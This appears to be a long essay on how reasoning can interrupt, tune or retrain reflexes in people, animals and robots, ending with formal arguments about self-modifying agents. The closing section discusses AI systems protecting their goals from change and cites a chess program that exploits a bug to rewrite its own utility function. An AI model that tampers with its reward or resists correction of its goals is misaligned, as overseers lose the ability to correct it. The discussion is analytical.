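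Participants can also improve their chances of stopping by waiting before they respond. If the person in the example slowed down by 50 milliseconds on average, they would fail to stop 60% of responses at the 300-millisecond delay, instead of 81%. Waiting makes the estimate of stopping time less reliable, so Verbruggen and colleagues recommend telling participants not to wait. Outside the laboratory, though, waiting would be a sensible way to prepare for a possible change of plan.

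A key press in this task is a prepared voluntary response, so the results can't show whether a person could stop a reflex. They do suggest how little time an override would have. Participants agreed before the trial that crosses meant "stop", so they didn't have to compare the consequences of pressing and not pressing. An override that required that comparison would presumably take longer.

If stopping takes 220 milliseconds, a stop signal would have to arrive 170 milliseconds before a muscle stretch to block a response that starts 50 milliseconds after the stretch, and 195 milliseconds before it to block one that starts 25 milliseconds after. In both cases, the person would be preparing for the stretch rather than reacting to it. The signal would also block the response only if the stopping process can act on the reflex at all.

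Longer-lasting reflexes, such as the Create 3's cliff reflex, give a planner more time to interrupt them if the architecture allows it.

### The point of no return

A different experiment tested how late people can cancel a movement they have started themselves, without an arrow to prompt it. It builds on work by the physiologist Benjamin Libet in the 1980s. Electrodes on the scalp pick up a slow change in voltage, called the readiness potential, which can begin more than a second before such a movement. Libet and his colleagues reported in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act* that it began at least several hundred milliseconds before the time when people said they first intended to move. Libet suggested that a person could still veto the movement after that. Reimer, in *What does it mean to inhibit an Action?*, notes that Libet conceived of this veto as immaterial, and that critics objected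 to the dualism. But experiments can test whether people can cancel a movement once the readiness potential has begun, whatever the mind is made of.

In *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements*, Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues (2015) had ten people play a game against a computer. Each person sat facing a light, with a button on the floor. According to *Free Will and Neuroscience*, they could press the button with a foot whenever they liked, starting about two seconds after the light turned green. Pressing while the light was green won a point, and pressing after it turned red lost one.

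In the first stage, the light turned red at random times. The researchers used the brain recordings from that stage to train a program to predict presses, and in the next two stages the program turned the light red as soon as it predicted one. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, a review from the same research group, reports that people won about two trials in three in the first stage but only one in three in the later stages. In those later stages, they pressed the button after the red light in about 20% of trials, and in about 15% they began to move but stopped before pressing it. The researchers detected the start of a movement from electrical activity in the calf.

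People rarely moved if the red light came on more than 200 milliseconds before the movement would have begun. If it came on later, they couldn't stop themselves from starting to move, but they could sometimes still avoid pressing the button and losing a point. The point of no return therefore applies only to starting the movement.

When a person stayed still after a red light, the researchers had to work out whether that person had cancelled a movement or had never been about to make one. So on 40% of the trials in the later stages, the computer recorded its prediction without turning the light red. Many of these silent predictions came more than 200 milliseconds before the person moved. When the light did turn red, predictions that early were almost never followed by a movement, which suggests that people had cancelled it. The researchers also found a second sign of preparation, a change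 in the brain's rhythms, when people stayed still after a prediction. This change did not appear after the random red lights of the first stage. They concluded that people who stayed still after a prediction had cancelled a movement on at least some trials.

The 200-millisecond limit isn't fixed. *Probing for Intentions* reports that Matsuhashi and Hallett put the point of no return at about 130 milliseconds, and according to the Berlin review, it probably varies from one movement to the next. The 200 milliseconds also include the time people need to see the red light and respond to it, so someone who changed their mind without a signal might have a different deadline. As in the stop-signal task, the participants had accepted the rule about red lights beforehand.

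The experiment nevertheless counts against the idea that an action cannot be stopped once unconscious preparation has begun. The readiness potential started more than a second before the movement, and people could cancel for most of that time. A stretch reflex has no such preparation before its trigger. The Berlin review also warns engineers against using brain signals to trigger critical actions early, because the person would lose the chance to reconsider. A machine that saved half a second this way could make a voluntary act more like a reflex.

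### Deciding whether to deliberate

An agent that has time to deliberate still has to decide whether to do so. That decision takes time too, and so does deciding how much time to spend on it. In principle, a robot rolling towards a staircase could spend so long on these decisions that it no longer has room to stop.

*Managing Deliberation and Reasoning in Real-Time AI Systems* (Ingrand and Georgeff, 1990) describes the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), a program that deals with this problem. PRS has a database of beliefs, a set of goals, a library of plans, and a structure that holds the plans it has adopted. On each cycle, it checks which plans its new beliefs and goals make applicable, adopts at most one of them, and carries out one small step of an adopted plan.

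Some of the plans, called metalevel plans, work on the system's own beliefs, goals and intentions rather than on the outside world. For example, PRS might use one to choose between two ordinary plans that fit the same situation, and another to consider whether to try again after a goal fails. PRS therefore reasons about its own goals, which the planners in Gat's robots didn't do.

If two metalevel plans are applicable, a further one can choose between them, and so on. When no new plan applies, PRS picks at random from the last set. As in Railton's argument about judging one's reasons, the regress ends in a step that needs no further judgement. PRS also limits deliberation by normally keeping to its chosen way of achieving a goal until that fails, even if a better one becomes available. A designer who thinks it worth the time can use a metalevel plan to reopen the choice.

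Because PRS carries out metalevel plans one step at a time, like any others, a new event can interrupt even a very long deliberation. Ingrand and Georgeff use this to prove a limit on reaction time, by which they mean the time PRS takes to notice an event. Let p be the longest time that one step can take, n the largest number of events per second, and t the time needed to find the plans that apply to one event. If the delay is R seconds, up to nR events can arrive during it, and each adds t to the work. So in the worst case

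R = p + nRt

and therefore

R = p / (1 − nt)

as long as nt is less than 1. With steps of up to one second, five events a second and 0.02 seconds per event, PRS notices everything within 1.11 seconds. At 45 events a second, the limit rises to 10 seconds, and at 50 there is no limit, because events arrive as fast as PRS can process them.

A robot moving at 0.306 metres per second would roll 34 centimetres during a delay of 1.11 seconds. If no step took longer than a twentieth of a second, the delay would fall to 0.056 seconds and the distance to 1.7 centimetres. PRS could then detect a cliff about as quickly as a reflex that checks its sensor twenty times a second.

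However, noticing the cliff doesn't stop the robot. Ingrand and Georgeff distinguish reaction time from response time, which lasts until the system has dealt with the event, and say they can't guarantee a limit on response time in general. They suggest that a designer either require every decision procedure to finish within a fixed time or add a special metalevel plan that suspends other tasks and starts an emergency procedure. That plan could use whatever partial answer the interrupted deliberation had reached, but it would need a guaranteed time limit of its own. Either way, the designer has to limit how long the agent may reason when a quick response matters.

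The Procedural Reasoning System (PRS) was tested on malfunctions in the small jets that control the space shuttle's orientation, including a faulty pressure sensor, a failed regulator and a leak. At least four mission controllers normally monitored these jets throughout a flight. PRS usually noticed events within a few sixtieths of a second and always in less than a second. Its response times were harder to interpret, because many procedures had to wait for something outside the program, such as an astronaut flipping a switch. Mission controllers judged that PRS carried out its procedures much faster than a person could. A one-second delay was acceptable for these jets, but it would be far too long for a robot trying to stop a fall or a reflex responding to a stretched muscle.

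### What speed decides

The timing evidence counts most against views that require an agent to approve or veto each reflex as it happens. In the stretch reflex, the earliest response starts before a voluntary reaction can begin. This is a problem for Frankfurt's guidance condition if the agent must be able to correct that response, rather than only prepare differently for the next one.

The instruction effect is evidence that reasoning can do more than observe and explain. To follow Hammond's instruction, his participants had to understand and accept it, and this changed an arm response that came too early to be an ordinary voluntary reaction. The first 50 milliseconds or so still give some support to the view that reasoning only observes and explains.

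Speed is also a good reason to let a reflex act without waiting for permission, but a much weaker reason to let it overrule a planner that has had plenty of time. If a robot's map shows a grating five metres ahead, the planner has about 16 seconds to consider it at the Create 3's normal top speed. Anyone who would deny the planner authority in that case has to argue that its judgement might be wrong, as the defenders of fixed safeguards do, and the measurements don't bear on that argument.

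These timings best support the view that reasoning sets reflexes up in advance. People don't need to decide within 50 milliseconds to resist a pull if they have already prepared to resist it. Those 16 seconds also give the planner ample time to lower its sensor's threshold or choose another corridor, and the training that changes a reflex doesn't have to fit between a stimulus and its response.

Preparation requires some warning, though. Rohlén and colleagues' participants had to see a target for about a third of a second before their earliest reflexes changed. If a stimulus comes without warning, the reflex runs with whatever settings it already has.

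## Which reflexes can be changed from above

Reasoning can change a reflex only if it has some pathway to the mechanism, so an agent may be unable to change one even with weeks to spare. Physiologists have looked for such pathways in people, monkeys and rodents. The reflexes they have studied range from a glance that most people can usually hold back as soon as they are asked, to a recoil that Charles Darwin couldn't prevent even after firmly resolving to stand still.

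### Looking away from a sudden target

When something appears at the edge of a person's vision, their eyes tend to jump to it. The superior colliculus, the midbrain structure that Byrnes describes as a separate visual system, can produce this jump quickly. In the antisaccade task, a person looks at a central point until a target appears on the left or right, and must then look equally far in the opposite direction. They have to hold back the reflexive glance and look at an empty spot instead.

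Healthy people typically look at the target by mistake on 20 to 25% of trials before looking the right way, according to *Antisaccade performance in schizophrenia*. The rate depends on the procedure. In *Impaired control of the oculomotor reflexes in Parkinson's disease*, healthy participants made errors on 4.8% of trials and patients on 8.8%. Both groups together made about twice as many errors when the central point disappeared as when it stayed on, presumably because a visible point helps hold the eyes in place.

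Age affects error rates more than the type of image does. In *Inhibiting saccades to a social stimulus*, the error rates were 52% for children, 42% for early adolescents, 24% for older adolescents and 21% for adults, while faces drew only slightly more mistaken glances than cars or meaningless patterns. Control declines later in life. In *Increased Attentional Focus Modulates Eye Movements in a Mixed Antisaccade Task*, older adults made errors on 48% of trials, compared with 27% for younger adults.

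The mistaken glances are faster than the correct movements. In *Performance Deficits in a Voluntary Saccade Task in Chinese “Express Saccade Makers”*, 60 ordinary participants took an average of 193 milliseconds to make a wrong glance and 290 to look the right way. A group of 16 people with unusually fast reflexive glances made their errors after 164 milliseconds. As in the stop-signal task, a faster response is harder to stop. This group's error rate was 41%, against 28% for the ordinary participants, although their correct movements were no slower.

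In this task, the instruction to look away from the target makes a reflexive glance at it less likely even before the target appears. Stefan Everling, Douglas Munoz and colleagues recorded from the superior colliculus of monkeys and found that neurons that help start eye movements were less active before the target appeared if the monkey was preparing to look away from it. The brain may also block some glances after the target appears. *Dissociable Roles of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex and Frontal Eye Fields* cites an experiment in which a magnetic pulse to the frontal lobe, 100 milliseconds after the target appeared, increased the number of mistaken glances, though other experiments with such pulses found no change in errors.

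People can do this without weeks of training. They hear the rule, understand it, and obey it on most trials, so this is the best example of reasoning directly controlling a reflex. But adults still fail on about one in every four or five trials, even though the rule is simple enough for a child to explain.

### What frontal damage takes away

Guitton, Buchtel and Douglas (1985), in *Frontal lobe lesions in man cause difficulties in suppressing reflexive glances*, gave the task to people who had had part of one frontal lobe removed to treat epilepsy. They tested ten patients about two weeks after surgery and seven others between one and 22 years after. For comparison, they tested seven patients with tissue missing from a temporal lobe, at the side of the brain, and nine healthy people.

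A small square flashed for a tenth of a second on one side of the screen. Soon afterwards a symbol with a gap appeared briefly on the other side, and the participant pointed a thumb the way the gap faced. Anyone still looking at the side where the square had flashed would miss the symbol.

When the task was to look at the square, the frontal patients did as well as everyone else. Their eyes started to move after an average of 168 milliseconds, compared with 162 for the healthy group. When they had to look away from the square, most of those with damage to both the outer and inner surfaces of the lobe kept glancing at it, and the difficulty was long-lasting. They also nearly always moved their eyes across the screen only after the symbol had appeared, instead of moving them early to wait for it.

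The patients tested soon after surgery had IQ scores in the normal range, so low general intelligence can't explain the failures. They presumably understood the rule but couldn't make their eyes follow it. This makes it harder to claim that reasoning has no effect on reflexes, because removing part of the brain removed control that people normally have.

It is less clear which part of the lobe matters most. *Saccadic eye movements in neurological disease* attributes the suppression to a signal from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer surface near the front. Guitton and his colleagues emphasised the nearby frontal eye field, but a patient studied later, with damage confined to the left frontal eye field, could hold back glances normally.

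### A pathway to the colliculus

In *Distinct prefrontal top-down circuits differentially modulate sensorimotor behavior*, Huda, Sipe and colleagues (2020) traced a similar kind of control in mice. They studied nerve fibres that run to the superior colliculus from the anterior cingulate cortex, a frontal region on the inner surface of each half of the brain. A cue appeared on one side of a screen, and the mouse, with its head fixed, had to bring the cue to the centre by rotating a ball with its forepaws, a movement that resembles turning towards the cue.

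The researchers used light to silence particular neurons on some trials. When they silenced the left colliculus, mice turned right less often and left more often. The same thing happened in untrained mice that were moving the ball spontaneously, so the left colliculus seems to have an innate bias towards turning right. Silencing only the fibres from the left cingulate cortex made mice turn left less often. The input from the cortex therefore normally works against the colliculus's bias.

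Other mice learned the reverse rule, moving the cue outwards as if turning away from it. Silencing the same fibres again reduced left turns, but this time the mice made more errors with cues on the right. Those cues required a mouse to turn left while its left colliculus favoured turning right, towards the cue. This is the part of the experiment that most resembles an antisaccade.

MIT News' *Cortex over reflex* describes the frontal region as overriding a reflexive inclination "when rules require". The senior author, Mriganka Sur, says in EurekAlert! (2020), "This is how a reflex is modulated by cortical control." The experiment shows a route by which the cortex can oppose the colliculus. But the fibres favoured the same direction of turn under both rules, so they can't fully explain how a mouse follows one rule instead of the other.

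The mechanism is also uncertain, because these fibres excite the cells they reach. They may activate inhibitory cells in the colliculus on the same side, or strengthen the colliculus on the other side. Because the mice learned both rules by practice, the experiment is evidence of a path for override, but not of reasoning that uses it.

### Holding a breath

Breathing is a rhythm rather than a single reflex, but it is innate, and a person can stop it immediately without training. This voluntary control uses a separate pathway from automatic breathing. Some patients with brainstem damage that interrupts the voluntary motor pathway breathe regularly but can't hold their breath.

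Most people can override the urge to breathe for only about a minute before they reach a breaking point and inhale, regardless of what they had intended. The breaking point doesn't seem to depend only on the levels of oxygen and carbon dioxide in the blood. In 1954, the physiologist Ward Fowler had people hold their breath to the breaking point and then breathe a mixture with too little oxygen and too much carbon dioxide to improve the state of their blood. They could then hold their breath again for about 20 seconds, apparently because the movement of breathing had relieved the urge.

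People can also delay the breaking point. A swimmer who breathes fast and deeply before a dive lowers the carbon dioxide in the blood, so the urge to breathe comes later. Because of this delay, some swimmers lose consciousness underwater before they feel any need to come up. This is probably the best human example for the view that reasoning should not be able to override some reflexes.

### Teaching a mouse not to flee

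Training can change some innate responses that an animal may be unable to hold back on demand. In *Overwriting an instinct* (Mederos, Blakely and colleagues, 2025), mice learned to stop fleeing from a dark disk that expands overhead like a diving bird. Untrained mice run to a shelter at the other end of the arena, and if they can reach it, they often keep fleeing from the disk over many repetitions and several sessions. The researchers therefore blocked the way to the shelter and showed the mice disks of gradually increasing contrast. When they then removed the barrier and showed the darkest disk six to ten times, the trained mice rarely fled.

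The researchers silenced different parts of the brain at different stages to find out where this learning happens. The higher visual areas in the table are regions of cortex that process signals beyond the primary visual cortex. The ventrolateral geniculate nucleus (vLGN) is a cluster of mostly inhibitory cells deep in the brain that can block escape by inhibiting the superior colliculus.

| What the researchers silenced | When | What the mice did |
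|---|---|---|
| Higher visual areas | Before any training | Fled as usual |
| Higher visual areas | During training | Failed to learn, and still fled afterwards |
| Higher visual areas | After training | Still held back from fleeing |
| Fibres from these areas to the vLGN | During training | Failed to learn |
| Fibres from these areas to the colliculus | During training | Learned normally |
| The vLGN | After training | Fled again |

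The cortex is therefore necessary for learning to suppress the escape, but not for the escape itself or for suppressing it later. The change is stored below the cortex, in the vLGN. Before training, other cells inhibit the vLGN cells that receive signals from the higher visual areas. During training, endocannabinoids, chemicals made in the brain that act on the same receptors as cannabis, lastingly weaken this inhibition. The vLGN cells then respond more strongly to the disk and inhibit the colliculus more. Mice didn't learn if the researchers blocked endocannabinoids in the vLGN. A drug that activated the endocannabinoid receptors there stopped the escapes for a long time without training.

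Despite the paper's title, this is closer to lasting tuning than to rewriting. Mice fled as soon as the researchers silenced the vLGN with light and stopped fleeing when the light was switched off, so the escape circuit was still intact. Evidence from untrained mice also suggests that the vLGN sets a threshold for fleeing. In *Flexible inhibitory control of visually evoked defensive behavior*, suppressing its inhibitory cells raised the chance that mice would flee a faint disk from 37% to 82%. Training can also restore a reflex. In *Extinction and subsequent updating of innate fear responses*, mice lost their response to the expanding disk through repeated exposure and recovered it through further learning.

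The mice met the disk repeatedly, nothing bad followed, and their fear response weakened. There is no sign that they reasoned about their fear. But the result shows that a higher part of the brain can change a lower one so thoroughly that the higher part is no longer needed. ATLANTIS had no equivalent, because its sequencer had to keep choosing the robot's routines.

### Retraining a spinal reflex

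Since the early 1980s, the neurologist Jonathan Wolpaw and his colleagues have trained monkeys, rats and people to change the stretch reflex or its electrically triggered counterpart, the H-reflex. They have done this even though the stretch reflex should be harder to change, because its fastest part bypasses the brain.

In the H-reflex version, equipment measures the twitch that follows each weak shock to a nerve in the leg. The animal gets a reward if the twitch is larger than a set value, or smaller if the aim is to shrink it. The shock comes only while the muscle's background activity is steady, so the animal can't succeed by tensing or relaxing the leg. The twitch is over too soon for a voluntary reaction to affect it. The animal can therefore earn more rewards only by keeping the spinal pathway in a different state before the shock arrives.

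In monkeys, the stretch reflex changed by roughly 8% within hours and then by 1% or 2% a day for weeks. Wolpaw's group usually counts training as successful if the reflex changes by at least 20% in the intended direction, and more than three-quarters of animals reach that standard.

In 2009, Aiko Thompson, Xiang Yang Chen and Wolpaw reported similar results in people. Over ten weeks, each participant completed six sessions to measure the reflex and then 24 to train it. A screen showed immediately whether each twitch in the calf had met the target. Six of the eight people who tried to enlarge the reflex succeeded, as did eight of the nine who tried to shrink it. Among those who succeeded, the reflex grew to an average of 140% of its original size or shrank to an average of 69%.

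The 31% reduction had two parts. After four to six sessions, people could make the reflex about 15% smaller while they were trying to, which is tuning. After about ten sessions, it also began to shrink when they weren't trying, and this lasting change eventually reached 16%. In people who enlarged the reflex, the corresponding figures were 13% and 27%. The lasting change is the best evidence of rewriting in people.

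At least some of the change is in the spinal cord. When Wolpaw and Chong Lee cut the cord above the relevant circuits in anaesthetised monkeys, the difference between the trained and untrained legs persisted for up to three days. But rats couldn't learn to shrink the reflex after Chen and Wolpaw had cut the corticospinal tract, the main pathway from the cortex to the spinal cord. When the tract was cut after rats had learned, the reduction disappeared over about ten days. Unlike these rats, the trained mice that no longer fled did not need the cortex to keep what they had learned.

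An overactive stretch reflex can make walking difficult after a spinal injury. In a small trial published in 2013, Thompson, Wolpaw and a colleague gave 30 training sessions to people whose injuries had left some connections between brain and legs intact. Two-thirds of those who trained reduced the reflex, and it was still smaller several months later. They also walked faster and more evenly. The rest did not improve, and neither did a comparison group whose reflexes the researchers only measured. But success wasn't assigned at random, so the people who succeeded may have been the ones most able to recover anyway. Experiments in rats give stronger evidence that changing a reflex can improve walking. Enlarging a reflex that injury had affected made a limping gait symmetrical again.

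These patients come closest to governing a hard-wired reflex by reflective reasoning. Someone can learn that an overactive reflex is making them stumble, decide to weaken it, and return to the laboratory 30 times to do so. They can choose that goal and stick to it by reasoning, but they can't reason out how to make the spinal cord respond less. They have to find that by trial and error, using a screen that gives them information their senses don't.

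### Reflexes held down since infancy

A newborn's fingers close around anything that presses on the palm, and a touch on the cheek makes the baby turn its head towards it. The grasp reflex usually fades by about six months, but growing up does not seem to remove it, because it can return in adults with frontal damage, especially to the inner surface of the lobe. Stroking such a patient's palm makes the hand close, and the patient may be unable to let go on purpose. The man who shouted at his own grasping hand also had damage near the front of the brain.

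The return of the grasp reflex suggests that its circuit survives throughout life and that the frontal lobe normally keeps it inactive. Neurologists call this release, an idea that goes back to John Hughlings Jackson in the nineteenth century. Some other infant reflexes also appear in healthy older people, which weakens the evidence somewhat. But if release is the right explanation, the frontal lobe keeps the reflex's threshold high all the time, even before anything touches the palm, without the person having to notice or decide anything.

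Loeb (2018), in *The Faustian Bargain of Learned Motor Behavior*, offers an explanation for people's control over innate behaviour. A foal can run beside its mother within minutes of birth because circuits in its spinal cord and brainstem already produce the movements. Human infants suppress more and more of this innate behaviour and spend years practising movements instead. Loeb argues that the cortex could not otherwise learn skills such as handling tools and speaking, for which the older circuits have no ready-made programs. The essay contains no new experiments, and its argument would be hard to test directly, but it suggests that this control comes first from development, since infants stop grasping everything that touches their hands without reasoning about it.

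### Darwin and the puff adder

In *The Expression of the Emotions in Man and Animals* (1872), Darwin describes putting his face close to the thick glass in front of a puff adder at London Zoo, determined not to jump back if it struck. Like visitors to the glass walkway, he had no doubt that the glass would protect him. But when the snake struck, "my resolution went for nothing", he wrote, and he jumped a yard or two backwards.

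Darwin failed even though he had time to prepare, a clear goal, and accurate information about the danger, which suggests that a firm intention is not enough. The mice stopped fleeing after repeated exposure, whereas Darwin relied on what he knew about glass. He might have learned to stand still if he had watched enough strikes, but his account doesn't show whether he would have.

Practice doesn't always remove the whole response. In the 1930s, the psychologists Carney Landis and William Hunt filmed people's reactions to gunshots and found that even experienced police marksmen blinked, though the rest of the startle was weaker.

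Wanting a reflex to happen can also suppress it. Darwin bet a dozen young men that they would not sneeze if they took snuff, although they all said that they always did. They took a pinch and wanted very much to sneeze, but their eyes only watered, and they lost the bet. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that an intention can affect a reflex without giving the person the control they want.

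### Six kinds of defensive behaviour

The neuroscientists Joseph LeDoux and Nathaniel Daw have proposed a classification that explains some of this pattern. They divide defensive behaviour into six kinds.

- Reflexes, such as startle or pulling a foot off a sharp stone, usually involve few muscles and grow with the strength of the stimulus.
- Fixed reaction patterns, such as freezing or fleeing, are innate too, but slower and more elaborate.
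- Habits continue whether or not they still do any good.
- Action–outcome behaviours depend on having learned that an action prevents harm.
- Implicit deliberation predicts the results of an action without conscious awareness.
- Explicit deliberation does so consciously, as when someone sees a threatening group ahead and decides to take another street.

Fixed reaction patterns leave more opportunity for control from above than reflexes do. The mice that Mederos and her colleagues recorded took an average of 1.73 seconds to start fleeing, more than 170 times as long as a rodent takes to startle. Which pattern an animal produces also depends partly on circumstances, such as how close a predator is. Animals tend to freeze when it is distant and flee or fight when it is close, so the mechanism must already take in more information than a simple reflex needs.

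Innate reactions can also compete with learned actions. Rats can learn to avoid a shock by moving to another compartment when they hear a warning, but freezing prevents this. Freezing depends on the central nucleus of the amygdala, a part of the brain that processes threats, but this kind of avoidance does not. Damage to the central nucleus stops rats freezing and makes them better at learning to avoid the shock. So an agent may find it easier to control an innate reaction when it has another action to take. People doing the antisaccade task have another place to look, whereas Darwin had only resolved not to move.

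But responses closer to simple reflexes aren't always harder to change than those closer to conscious plans. Startle is one of the fastest reflexes, yet a light that has previously come before shocks makes it stronger. The H-reflex has one of the simplest circuits in the body, and people can train it to shrink by about a third. Darwin's leap was slower and more elaborate than either, but a firm intention didn't stop it. The classification is a better guide to what an agent can stop in the moment than to what it can change over weeks.

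### One property or several

The cases come out in a different order depending on whether the test is immediate control or lasting change.

| Response | Can the agent hold it back at once? | Can training change it lastingly? |
|---|---|---|
| Glance at a sudden target | Usually | Practice reduces errors |
| Breathing | Until the breaking point | Practice delays the breaking point |
| Flight from an expanding disk | Unknown, since nobody can instruct a mouse | Yes, and further learning can reverse it |
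| H-reflex | No, though people learn to prepare a smaller one | Yes, by 16 to 27% even when the person isn't trying |
| Infant grasp | Healthy adults have no need to | It fades with development and can return after damage |
| Recoil from a striking snake | Darwin couldn't | Unknown |

Calling all of these responses hard-wired can be misleading, because the word suggests at least three things: that the response develops without learning, that it works without help from the rest of the brain, and that nothing can change it. A mouse's flight from an expanding disk has the first two properties but not the third. Each property also comes in degrees. For example, the spinal cord can produce an H-reflex on its own, but the brain influences the reflex's size.

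Whether a reflex can be changed therefore depends on whether a pathway from the higher processes ends on the reflex's circuit or on something that controls that circuit. Knowing where the response comes from isn't enough to tell, as the software setting that disables the Create 3's cliff reflex also shows. Training also needs a signal that shows whether the response is changing in the right direction. People already had the pathway for changing the H-reflex, but they couldn't make much use of it until they had a screen that gave them this signal.

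## Whether an agent that could rewrite its reflexes would keep them

People can shrink the H-reflex by about a third with weeks of training, but they can't remove it by directly editing the spinal circuit. Theorists often consider an idealised agent that can inspect all its mechanisms, predict what a change would do, and make the change at any time. Neither speed nor access limits this agent, so it would keep its reflexes only if it had a reason to.

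### When a reflex is worth keeping

A reflex is worth keeping if it prevents more harm than its false alarms cause. Let λ be the number of real dangers per hour, L the loss from each one that the agent doesn't escape, and e the amount by which the reflex raises the chance of escape. Let f be the number of false alarms per hour and c the cost of each. The agent should keep the reflex if

λLe > fc

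Suppose a robot comes to an unexpected drop once every 100 hours and loses 1,000 minutes of work if it falls. It escapes 15% of the time without its cliff reflex and 95% of the time with it, so e, the increase in its chance of escape, is 0.8. The reflex also stops it at a harmless piece of floor once every two hours, which wastes four minutes each time. In an average hour, the reflex saves 0.01 × 1,000 × 0.8 = 8 minutes and wastes 0.5 × 4 = 2, a net gain of 6. The robot is much better off with the reflex, even though about 98% of the alarms are false.

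The robot would be better off without the reflex if drops became rarer than one in 400 hours. The same would be true if the planner improved until the robot could escape more than 75% of the time without the reflex, because the reflex would then add less than 20 percentage points. This fits Sloman's point that the need for crude alarms shrinks as reasoning gets faster. A robot that moves to a building without stairs would also gain by turning the reflex off, though if it might move back, switching the reflex off is better than deleting it.

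The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse applies the same trade-off to animals in *The smoke detector principle* (2018). He calculates that if running from a possible lion uses 100 calories, gives complete protection and prevents a loss of 10,000 calories, an animal should run whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. At that threshold, 99% of its flights are false alarms.

### Switching the reflex off where it seems safe

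An agent with full access to its reflexes could keep one but suppress it in some situations. The robot's planner could suppress the cliff reflex only in places it judges safe, such as gratings on the map. Suppose this removes 80% of the false alarms and, because the planner makes mistakes, 5% of the true ones. The reflex then saves 7.6 minutes an hour and its false alarms waste 0.4, so the net gain rises from 6 minutes an hour to 7.2.

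This advantage disappears if the planner suppresses 20% of the true alarms. The reflex then saves only 6.4 minutes and still costs 0.4, so the robot gains 6 minutes an hour, exactly what it gained by leaving the reflex alone. In general, if the planner suppresses a share a of the false alarms and a share b of the true ones, suppression helps only when

afc > bλLe

With the robot's figures, b must be less than a quarter of a, so even a planner that removed every false alarm would do harm if it also removed more than a quarter of the true ones. A true alarm is worth 800 minutes and a false one wastes 4, so by the same condition the planner should suppress the reflex in a particular place only if fewer than about 1 in 200 alarms there would be true.

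It is hard for the robot to learn from experience whether its planner is accurate enough. The benefit of suppression shows up within a day, since a false alarm used to interrupt the robot every two hours. A planner that suppresses 20% of true alarms is no better than leaving the reflex alone, but it makes that mistake only once in 500 hours on average. About 37% of robots with such a planner would get through their first 500 hours without suppressing a true alarm.

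Drugs that block coughing, fever or vomiting are a human version of this filter. Nesse notes that doctors can often use them safely because such responses tend to be stronger than the situation requires. Occasionally the drugs do serious harm, as when they suppress coughing too much after surgery and the patient develops pneumonia.

These results are only as accurate as the rates used to calculate them, and they depend heavily on L. If a fall lost the robot 10,000 minutes instead of 1,000, the unfiltered reflex would gain 78 minutes an hour. A planner that suppressed 5% of the true alarms would reduce that to 75.6, so the filter that helped before would now do harm. If a fall would destroy the robot, L would have to include all its future work, which is a strong reason to leave the reflex alone.

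### Goals and policies

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made a well-known argument that intelligent agents would protect their goals from change. The same argument might seem to apply to their reflexes. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), written for a 2008 conference on artificial intelligence, identifies tendencies that he expects in any sufficiently advanced AI system unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of his presentation, he imagines an agent that loves books acquiring the goal of burning them, perhaps at an arsonist's suggestion. With that goal, the agent would work against everything it now wants. Because it judges the change by its present goals, it has a strong reason to prevent it.

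Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls this reason goal-content integrity. He also warns against Omohundro's word "drive", which suggests an urge like hunger that willpower might resist. Most people have a reason to file their tax returns, but we wouldn't call it a drive. An agent can likewise have a reason to protect its goals without any special mechanism for doing so.

Bostrom limits the argument to final goals, the things an agent wants for their own sake. He expects an intelligent agent to change its subgoals routinely as it learns more. A robot whose final goal is to deliver parcels may drop the subgoal of using a certain corridor once it finds a shorter one.

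The argument doesn't show that an agent would keep its reflexes either, because a reflex is part of the agent's policy. A policy specifies what the agent does in each situation, whereas a utility function assigns values to outcomes. An agent judges changes to its policy by its utility function, so it has the same reason to remove a harmful reflex as to stop using a slow corridor. The robot's wish to stay in one piece gives it a reason to keep the cliff reflex only while the reflex helps it do so.

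An agent could still value a reflex for its own sake. Bostrom allows that an agent may have preferences about what kind of agent to be, such as wanting to be motivated by compassion. Someone might want to remain a person who flinches at another's pain, even if the flinch never helps anyone. In that case the reflex is part of her utility function as well as her policy, so the argument for goal preservation applies to it.

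In animals, reflexes and goals may be difficult to separate. In Byrnes's model, one part of the brain contains both reflexes and the circuits that make things feel good or bad. Changing that part could weaken a person's flinch and also alter what she wants, so she would have to judge the change partly as a change to her goals.

Omohundro and Bostrom's argument is informal. It assumes that the agent can predict how a change would affect its later behaviour, and that it judges the result by its current goals. People often don't meet these conditions. Bostrom points out that they seem happy to let their values drift, possibly because they don't know exactly what those values are. Someone may even decide to have a child expecting to love it in a way that she doesn't yet care about.

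### What an agent expects of its later self

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, formalized the argument mathematically and found conditions under which it fails. At each step, the agent in their model chooses both an ordinary action and the policy or utility function it will use at the next step. They compared three kinds of agent, which differ in how they calculate the value of the future.

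| Agent | Judges a future step by | Expects its later actions to come from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Its present policy | Wants to change its utility function |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present policy | May change itself by accident |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | Whatever policy it will have then | Makes only harmless changes |

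Suppose each step has a utility between 0 and 1, and each later step counts for 90% as much as the one before. A perfect future is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. If the robot gets 0.9 per step with its cliff reflex and 0.5 without it, its future after the change is worth 9 if it keeps the reflex and 5 if it deletes it.

The realistic agent correctly predicts both values and keeps the reflex. The ignorant agent predicts the future as if its present policy, including the reflex, would never change. It therefore values both choices at 9 and might delete the reflex for no reason. The hedonistic agent would score higher than with either choice by adopting a utility function that assigns 1 to everything that could happen. Its future would then be worth 10 under the new function, and it would have no reason to care whether it falls down the stairs.

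Everitt and his colleagues illustrate the hedonistic case with a program that is supposed to win at chess. It discovers a bug that lets it change its own utility function, and it does so to get maximum utility however the game goes. A realistic program that found the same bug would leave its utility function alone, because it would predict that changing it would lead it to play worse chess.

Their theorem about the realistic agent makes this precise. Let h be everything that has happened so far, π₁ the original policy, and πₜ the policy that the agent has at step t. Let Q₁ be the expected value of an action by the original utility function. If the original policy was optimal, then at every step

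Q₁(h, πₜ(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h))

So however often the agent has modified itself, its actions are still as good by its original standard as those of its initial policy. Bill Hibbard had earlier shown only that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. The new theorem covers every optimal policy, including those that break ties at random.

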